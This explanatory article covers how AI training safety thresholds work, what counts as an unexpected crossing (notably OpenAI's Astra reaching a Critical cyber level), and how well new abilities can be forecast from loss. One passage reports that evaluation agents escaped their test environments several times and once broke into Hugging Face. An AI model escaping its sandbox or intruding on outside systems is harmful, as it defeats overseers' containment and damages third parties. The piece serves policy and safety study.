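# When an AI training run unexpectedly crosses a safety threshold

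## How safety thresholds for AI training work

A safety threshold for AI training is a limit that a developer, a legislature or a group of states sets in advance. When a model reaches it, the developer must have stronger protections in place before releasing the model, using it inside the company or training it further. These protections, known as safeguards, include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of the model's actions and security against theft. AI companies set most of the thresholds in use in 2026 and publish them in policies called safety frameworks, which a few laws now require. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a training run can cross a threshold that the developer didn't intend to reach.

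### Training and testing a model

A training run is the process that produces a model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are initially random. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and computer code, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the network better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use, because it continues the user's text instead of answering it.

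Further training makes the model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers and then usually use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as programming problems or long jobs with software tools, a grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. According to OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), progress in reasoning can now produce new abilities with less training than older methods needed. Dangerous abilities may therefore appear late, in a fairly short stage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts reinforcement learning runs on the company's most advanced models among its highest-risk work, because such runs can combine strong abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

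Engineers choose a model's network structure, training data and grading, but they do not specify its abilities, which develop as training adjusts the model's parameters. They cannot tell by looking at these billions of numbers whether the model could break into a power company's network, so they have to test the finished model or checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Such a test, called an evaluation, might be a set of questions on virology, a simulated computer network to attack, or a trial that compares how far novices get in planning laboratory work with and without the model's help.

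Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. A model may fail at a task when simply asked to do it, but succeed with a better prompt, tools and several attempts. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation. OpenAI says it aims to approximate what a determined adversary could extract. Its testers use the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. If the company plans to publish the weights, its testers should also train the model further on the dangerous task, since outsiders could do the same. OpenAI still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because elicitation techniques keep improving.

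### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The easiest thing to regulate is the amount of calculation. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For pre-training, engineers use a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens, or word fragments, takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. This is just below the European Union's threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for "frontier models" at 10^26. A developer can calculate the number of operations before the run begins, and an inspector could in principle check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

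Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and a new scaffold can make a finished model more capable without extra training. OpenAI also applies its framework to some cases that a count of operations could easily miss, including unexpected increases in the abilities of "distilled" models, which developers train with relatively little compute on the outputs of larger models.

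A capability threshold describes the worrying ability itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. This kind of threshold is much closer to the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. But somebody has to decide how much help is significant, and the answer rests on tests whose results depend on elicitation, or how well testers draw out what a model can do. Cybersecurity is a hard case, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading developers. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, and the standard can change over time, since a technique that counts as advanced today may be routine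 defensive practice in a few years.

Risk thresholds apply to the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) places them after capability thresholds. Crossing a capability threshold shows that a model could enable extreme harm, and a risk threshold then determines whether the developer may release it or train it further. The distinction matters because two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one is protected by filters and monitoring while anyone can download the other.

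Of these quantities, the public has most reason to care about risk, but risk is also the hardest to measure. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from long records of component failures. AI developers have no comparable records, so their estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do give often come from consulting experts. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its test for releasing a model is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but it doesn't set a numerical limit for that risk.

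Developers also disagree about the baseline for measuring a model's risk. They can compare the model with the world at a fixed date, such as 2023, which keeps the standard constant but holds back a company that follows it when its rivals do not. Or they can count only the risk that the model adds to what other systems already make possible. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this method invites "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows large without any one of them crossing a threshold.

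Risk is the more direct measure of danger, but it is hard to estimate before training, when compute is easy to know. The European and Californian rules partly address this by using different measures for different purposes. Compute helps determine which developers the law covers, and those developers must then set their own thresholds, based largely on capability.

### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later described it as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist when the policy was written but could emerge rapidly. The framework relied on conditional, or "if-then", commitments, which require the company to introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. One such set, called ASL-3, was mainly a response to the danger that a model might help people of modest means and expertise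 make chemical or biological weapons. It included programs that screen users' inputs and the model's answers. Anthropic began applying it to the relevant models in May 2025.

With a safety threshold, a developer can put off building expensive protections against abilities that may be years away. The threshold also provides a definite trigger, which makes delay harder to excuse once those abilities arrive. People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will appear can still agree on what should happen if it does.

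OpenAI, for example, has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, called High and Critical. High marks a large increase in a familiar danger, while Critical marks an unprecedented one. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks, chiefly the shortage of skilled people. It might do so by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

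The two levels also take effect at different stages. For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own harmful behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. The Critical level restricts training itself, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The April 2025 version of the framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and by September it had placed another, Astra, at Critical.

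Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. A test score alone does not decide the level. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a study by outside evaluators. The panel then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

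### Which developers have frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more have joined them since. METR, a research organisation that helped to develop the idea, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Williams and Freund also counted twelve in March 2026, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

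METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic's was one of the eight, but in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that a company that stopped alone would lose its place to less careful rivals. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, while Microsoft chose qualitative descriptions for flexibility.

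Outside assessors have found weaknesses in developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the same number of developers and gave a median score of about 18 per cent. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would still have scored only 54 per cent. The paper found commitments so vague that a reader could not predict a company's decisions or check afterwards whether it had kept them. Five developers published or updated frameworks before the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). These documents were fuller, but the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, found that some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

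These weaknesses matter more now that California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all build on the frameworks. The Californian law requires large developers to publish a framework, including the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. Developers who sign the European code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

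### Seeing the threshold in advance

A rule against crossing a safety threshold unprepared depends on the developer being able to predict the crossing. OpenAI explicitly relies on such predictions. It promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it requires extra protection for models it forecasts will reach the Critical level as well as for those that already have.

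Some thresholds are defined so that a company may expect to cross them but can confirm the crossing only after much of the progress has happened. One of OpenAI's two signs of Critical ability in AI self-improvement is that a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator". Anthropic has a similar test, a doubling of the rate of AI progress. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, then a doubled rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

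Tests run on time may also fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found its fixed levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. In its July 2026 policy, the company acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

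OpenAI had less warning than it planned for. In April 2025, it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had already reached it. Eleven days later, OpenAI still described a revision of the framework as future work.

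## What counts as an unexpected crossing

A model crosses a threshold when its capabilities, or the compute used to train it, reach the level the threshold sets, whether or not anyone knows it. A crossing is unexpected if the developer did not plan for the model to reach the threshold when it did. A breach is a crossing without the protections, permission or notice that the rule requires.

If a model crosses a threshold when every required safeguard is ready, nobody has broken a rule. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it launched the model with them anyway, so the required protections were in place even if Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The case of OpenAI's Astra is less clear. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed the model's development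 until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified those safeguards, and OpenAI paused only the activities that did not yet meet its new security controls. Whether this breached the framework depends on how complete the specification was by then, which outsiders cannot easily check.

A developer can also violate its framework without any model crossing a threshold. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late because its testers had used the time to improve their elicitation. Whether an event is a lapse like this, a crossing or a breach matters legally, because California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*,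 however, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If the law punished every crossing, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

Cases differ in which kind of threshold the model passed, when the crossing happened, and when somebody found it. They also differ in whether the developer has established the crossing or just can't rule one out, and in whether the developer foresaw it, could have foreseen it, or could not have.

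### Compute limits and other thresholds

Developers rarely pass a compute threshold by accident, because the number of operations follows from choices they make before the run. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which is where the 6 in the rule of thumb comes from. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

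6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The run would use 3.6 times as much computing as the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one. It would pass the European limit after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through, and the developer could estimate the date in advance. To pass the Californian limit by mistake, the developer would have to train on almost 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion and pay for nearly three times as much computing.

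The main exception is training that follows pre-training. The European and Californian rules both count cumulative compute, so a developer that stops pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations, below California's limit, would exceed it after another 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The amount of reinforcement learning is harder to fix in advance, because a company may continue for as long as the model improves, and the number of tokens processed depends on the model's own attempts at each task. A company that builds on another developer's model may not know how much compute went into that model.

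Some apparent crossings result from how operations are counted. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model with 400 billion parameters used only 40 billion per token, the same run would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European limit. An inspector who multiplied by all 400 billion would wrongly report a crossing.

No such formula exists for capability thresholds, so most unexpected crossings involve them. A model can also cross a risk threshold without changing. If someone publishes a reliable way around a released model's filters, the model is no more capable than before, but the remaining risk is higher. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also describes outcome-based thresholds. The developer lists outcomes it will not tolerate and scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether its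 model could "uniquely enable" one. Under that wording, a rival's release can move a model back below the threshold, because the model is then no longer unique.

### When it happened and when somebody found it

Astra must have acquired its abilities during training, before OpenAI announced its doubts about the model, but nobody knows on which day. Until a developer discovers a crossing, it handles the model under precautions meant for a weaker one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that agents in OpenAI's evaluations had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, and had once broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra took no part in the break-in, but a model with stronger cyber abilities in the same test environments could have done more damage.

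The delay can last for months, and the developer may not accept that there was a crossing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold by that date.

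A developer can also declare a crossing before it has seen one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes a 10 November securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was below the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Under the definition used here, the filing is a forecast of a crossing. The case fits the definition awkwardly, though, because a rate of progress is a property of a whole research programme, not of any single model.

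### How certain it is, and who saw it coming

On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It wrote of "preliminary evidence" on 18 August, and on 1 September it concluded that the model met the threshold. By then, Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the host computer, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

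A model can show a warning sign well short of a confirmed crossing. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model for Amazon. Participants with little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, using either the model or ordinary internet search. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Experts rated between 19 and 69 per cent of the sampled output as expert-level instruction, depending on the field, so the model exceeded the study's 10 per cent mark in all four fields. But the researchers had decided in advance that confirming a crossing would also require a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both in plans written from scratch and in revisions of existing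 plans. Only the radiological results met this standard.

Whether a developer foresaw a crossing can be checked in the record. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that models in the near future might need ASL-3 safeguards, and its next launch, Opus 4, was the first to get them. A crossing that no one predicted may still have been foreseeable, if a competent developer with the same information would have expected it. Judging that requires evidence about how well anyone can forecast new abilities. OpenAI's position before August 2026 was somewhere between foreseeing a crossing and not foreseeing one. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level below Critical, so it knew that a Critical model might come next but apparently not how soon.

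### Hard cases

Suppose a model fails every test for dangerous capabilities at release, but a year later someone builds a tool that lets it pass. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model together with its tools. Under such a rule, the model crosses the threshold when the tool is built, if nobody could reasonably have built it sooner. The developer then has to act even though only the tools have changed, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives improved scaffolding as a reason to update safeguards on an unchanged model. But if a competent engineer could have built the tool in a weekend at the time of release, the model had already crossed the threshold and the tests missed it. Releasing it without the required safeguards was then a breach, though possibly an innocent one.

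A developer may also reword a threshold after the run. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling overall progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. A model that doubled only productivity would have crossed the threshold under the second reading but not the first. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress, and said that this clarification did not significantly change the policy. In May it also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to both thresholds.

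The fairest rule is to judge each decision by the wording in force when the developer made it, and to apply the new wording from then on. If the two wordings give different answers for an existing model, the developer should publish both. Otherwise it could undo a crossing by changing the wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily distinguish such weakening from legitimate adaptation unless the company explains its changes. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its recent revisions.

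Sometimes a checkpoint passes a test for a dangerous capability and the final model does not. The checkpoint's result may be luck. If a test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and a developer runs it on ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent (somewhat less in practice, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other). But if the result holds up when testers repeat the test, the crossing was real. Someone could steal or use the checkpoint file, so protection against theft must cover it for as long as it exists.

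The final model may still be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues report that after the radiological result, Amazon added training examples aimed at the dangerous uses it had found and updated its content filters. In a repeat of the tests, the model no longer exceeded the criteria. This is good evidence that the protected product is safer, but weaker evidence about the underlying ability, because training a model to refuse can leave its knowledge intact, and anyone who obtained the weights might be able to train the refusals away. The repeat test may be enough to show that the model is below a risk threshold, but for a capability threshold the developer would also need to test a version that does not refuse.

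The last hard case is a crossing that the test was too weak to detect. The model has still crossed the threshold, but how far the developer is to blame depends on whether better tests were available. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. But if one of them had crossed a threshold unnoticed, the company could hardly have called the crossing undetectable, because both techniques were well known.

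### Acting on doubt or waiting for proof

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI acted on a similar basis with Astra. Requiring safeguards only once the developer had established the crossing would have meant 25 more days of work on Astra before the stricter controls became compulsory.

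Adding safeguards before a crossing is confirmed can make sense even if a crossing is unlikely. If safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L if the model is over the threshold, they are worth having when the probability of a crossing is greater than C / L. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, a probability of one in a thousand is enough. Nobody knows these numbers well, but a developer that waits for proof is acting as if C and L were almost equal. A developer can also remove safeguards that prove unnecessary, as Anthropic reserved the right to do with the ASL-3 safeguards if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, but it cannot take back stolen weights.

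False alarms still cause problems. ASL-3 filters sometimes block legitimate questions. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra might slow or stop harmless work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and said it expected the checks to interfere more at launch than it ultimately wanted. It also gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first, so most defenders had to wait for a tool that could help them find flaws before attackers did.

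The standard can stop distinguishing between models as they improve. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. The standard also gives developers a reason to test poorly if they can treat a model's failure on an easy test as proof that it is safe. Its value therefore depends on a minimum quality of elicitation.

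Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold can also leave the developer's other obligations unclear. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an essay on the EA Forum, a reader asked how a model that had "reached ASL-3" differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept an earlier promise if only the first kind of model triggered it. Anthropic also found that its own uncertainty gave it a "weak external case" for joint action across the industry.

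Proof would be more persuasive, but it is slow and expensive. The Amazon study needed 527 usable sets of participants and dozens of experts. Because nobody could carry out the plans, even its confirmed result rests on expert judgement of what would have worked. A strict test can also miss real dangers. In the chemical part of the study, the model's help with the operational side of revised plans fell just short of the limit, which does not show that the model is safe.

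The two standards suit different decisions. Serious doubt is reason enough to introduce safeguards, because the developer can relax them later. Imposing a penalty or accusing a rival of breaking an agreement requires firmer evidence. Some precautions don't require a verdict. For example, Anthropic promised in late 2025 to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it could show that the model had crossed the threshold.

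## How well new abilities can be predicted

Before a large training run starts, a developer can predict quite accurately how well the model will guess the next word of a text. Predicting its other abilities, such as breaking into a network or planning an experiment, is much harder. Capability thresholds concern abilities like these, so how much warning a developer gets depends on how closely these abilities follow the model's skill at guessing words.

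### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Pre-training penalises the model according to the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and researchers call the average penalty the loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers measure loss on text kept out of the training data, because a model could score well on its training text by memorising it.

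Loss falls with scale along a regular curve known as a scaling law. In its simplest form:

error = α × F^(−β)

Here F is the training compute, and α and β are constants that researchers estimate from a series of small runs. If β is 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the error by about 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase reduces the remaining error by about 11 per cent again. The developer extends the curve to the size of the large run to predict its result.

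*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a public test of the method. The Marin team, which develops AI models in the open, announced a predicted loss of 2.252 before it launched a run of 10^23 operations, and the finished model's loss was lower. The model had 129 billion parameters and used 16 billion of them for each token, so by the rule of thumb it trained on about a trillion tokens. Because the team published the forecast first, it could not adjust the method to fit the result, as a researcher can when fitting a curve afterwards. But the run was only a hundredth of the size at which the European threshold applies. The forecast also underestimated the model's performance, which is the wrong direction for an error when the purpose is safety.

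Particular abilities can appear much more suddenly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes an early example, the "induction head", a small mechanism inside the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models in 2022 and found that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as these mechanisms formed. The amount by which earlier text improved the models' predictions rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, measured on the same scale as loss. Loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, so a skill that matters in only a few of them can appear quickly while the average continues to fall smoothly.

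### The argument over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) gave the problem its usual name. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. In multi-step arithmetic, a standard example, scores stayed near the level of random guessing as models grew, then rose steeply. If dangerous abilities behave this way, a developer could test each new model, find no sign of them, and still cross a safety threshold on the next training run.

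Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and mistakes at different steps are unrelated, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

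| Accuracy per step | Success on ten steps | Success on fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

When accuracy per step goes from 90 to 95 per cent, success on the ten-step task rises by 25 points. On the fifty-step task, success rises little until accuracy passes 95 per cent, and then it climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that giving partial credit would usually turn the jump into a smooth, predictable improvement.

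According to Kendiukhov, other researchers tested the reply directly and found that some sharp jumps remain even with continuous scores. Kendiukhov favours an explanation based on loss, which seems to predict abilities better than a model's number of parameters does. A model's results on a hard task stay at chance level until its loss falls below a critical level. On this account the jumps are real, and a developer that knew the critical level could predict them by forecasting the loss. But the critical level is hard to know for an ability that no model has yet shown.

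Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the scoring, the safety problem remains, because an exploit either works or fails. If an attack needs ten steps and the model gets only nine right, the attack fails. The all-or-nothing score, which does jump, is therefore the one that tracks the danger.

Recording a model's accuracy on each step of a task can help a developer forecast when models will be able to complete the whole task. A model that gets 60 per cent of the steps right completes a ten-step task about once in 165 attempts, so a developer that runs the test 100 times has a 55 per cent chance of seeing no success. If the next model gets 90 per cent of the steps right, the score rises from zero to about 35 per cent. A developer that had recorded the accuracy per step would have known that the first model was already making progress on the task.

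This kind of forecast still has a wide margin of error. If a developer expects 95 per cent accuracy per step and the true figure is between 93 and 97, the success rate on the whole task could be from 48 to 74 per cent. Mistakes at different steps may also be related. A model that learns to notice and correct its own errors improves at every step at once, which could make even the accuracy per step rise abruptly. The developer also needs to know what the steps are. Testers can list them for a familiar type of attack, but OpenAI's Critical threshold includes new types of attack, for which no list exists.

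### Forecasting test scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for predicting how models will score on demanding tests of their work as agents, which involves carrying out long tasks with software tools. Some methods predict the score directly from a model's training compute or release date. Others first predict a measure of the model's general strength, then use that to predict the score. One such measure combines a model's results on many tests into a single number. Another is an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players, calculated from people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. The researchers backtested the methods by forecasting the results of newer models using only data from older ones.

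Apollo Research's summary of the study gives forecasts for three tests: SWE-Bench (fixing faults in real software), Cybench (hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering). For each, the researchers predicted a future model's Elo rating from its release date, then its test score from that rating. They made a low and a high forecast, depending on the amount of elicitation.

Using a general measure to predict a model's hacking ability makes sense if that ability rises with the model's overall strength. This is probably true on average, but a developer can use reinforcement learning to improve one skill much faster than the rest. People's votes on chat answers are also a rather indirect measure of whether a model can take over a computer.

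Backtesting shows how well a method works while progress continues at roughly its old pace, but that pace sometimes changes. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The length of the tasks AI agents can complete, as measured by METR, began to grow 40 per cent faster in October of that year. Both changes came around when developers started to put more effort into reinforcement learning and released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

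If the best score had been rising by 8 points a year, a forecaster would have expected a gain of 16 points over the next two years. With a 90 per cent acceleration, the true gain would be about 30 points, almost twice the forecast, even though the forecast fitted all the earlier data. Such a change takes time to notice, because one strong model could be an outlier. Even in hindsight, the two measures give dates for the change that are six months apart.

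A more recent analysis tried to separate the effect of pre-training from everything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the loss of the pre-trained model on text written after its training data ended. He then fitted an equation of this form:

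index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c measures how fast scores rise over time among models with equally good pre-training. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52 per cent, interval 35 to 75) came from something that loss does not measure, mainly better training after pre-training.

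The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, which is impressive for two inputs. But Ivanov fitted it to only 19 models, whose scores he already knew, so the fit is bound to look better than a true forecast would. He is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The index is a broad average, but a developer needs to know about particular dangerous abilities. A new model could score exactly as the equation predicts and still be unusually good at finding software flaws.

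### Pachocki and Kaplan on loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed making loss a standard measure of progress across the industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many techniques used to build AI systems mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, the most important thing to track is how well the model predicts. He wants developers to use loss in shared safety limits.

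To support the proposal, he published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

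These differences look tiny. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent (geometric mean), and the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs gave it about 47 per cent. That increase doesn't suggest an ability to do original mathematics, and the link became clear only after OpenAI had the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) includes a remark on the graph by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki likewise gives a level of loss in his forecast for the next range but describes the new abilities only as transformative.

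Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to show how much this matters. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) report the figures, with abilities measured on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

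| Model | Pre-training loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. If Anthropic's version of the index has the same scale as the original, 22 points is about sixteen months of progress at the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI measured at the frontier. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so ranking the two by loss would have put them in the wrong order. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal losses.

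Kaplan concludes that loss usually gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A developer approaching a threshold needs an upper bound. A low loss can indicate that a model is probably strong, but a disappointing loss doesn't show that the model will stay below the threshold if a long stage of reinforcement learning is still to come.

The two companies disagree less on this than headlines suggest. Pachocki acknowledges that loss misses advances outside pre-training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists three further weaknesses that he also acknowledges: developers' figures are hard to compare, loss is detached from the tests people use to make decisions, and nobody knows how low it can go. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and supports sharing such data. Each company measures loss on its own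 code, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

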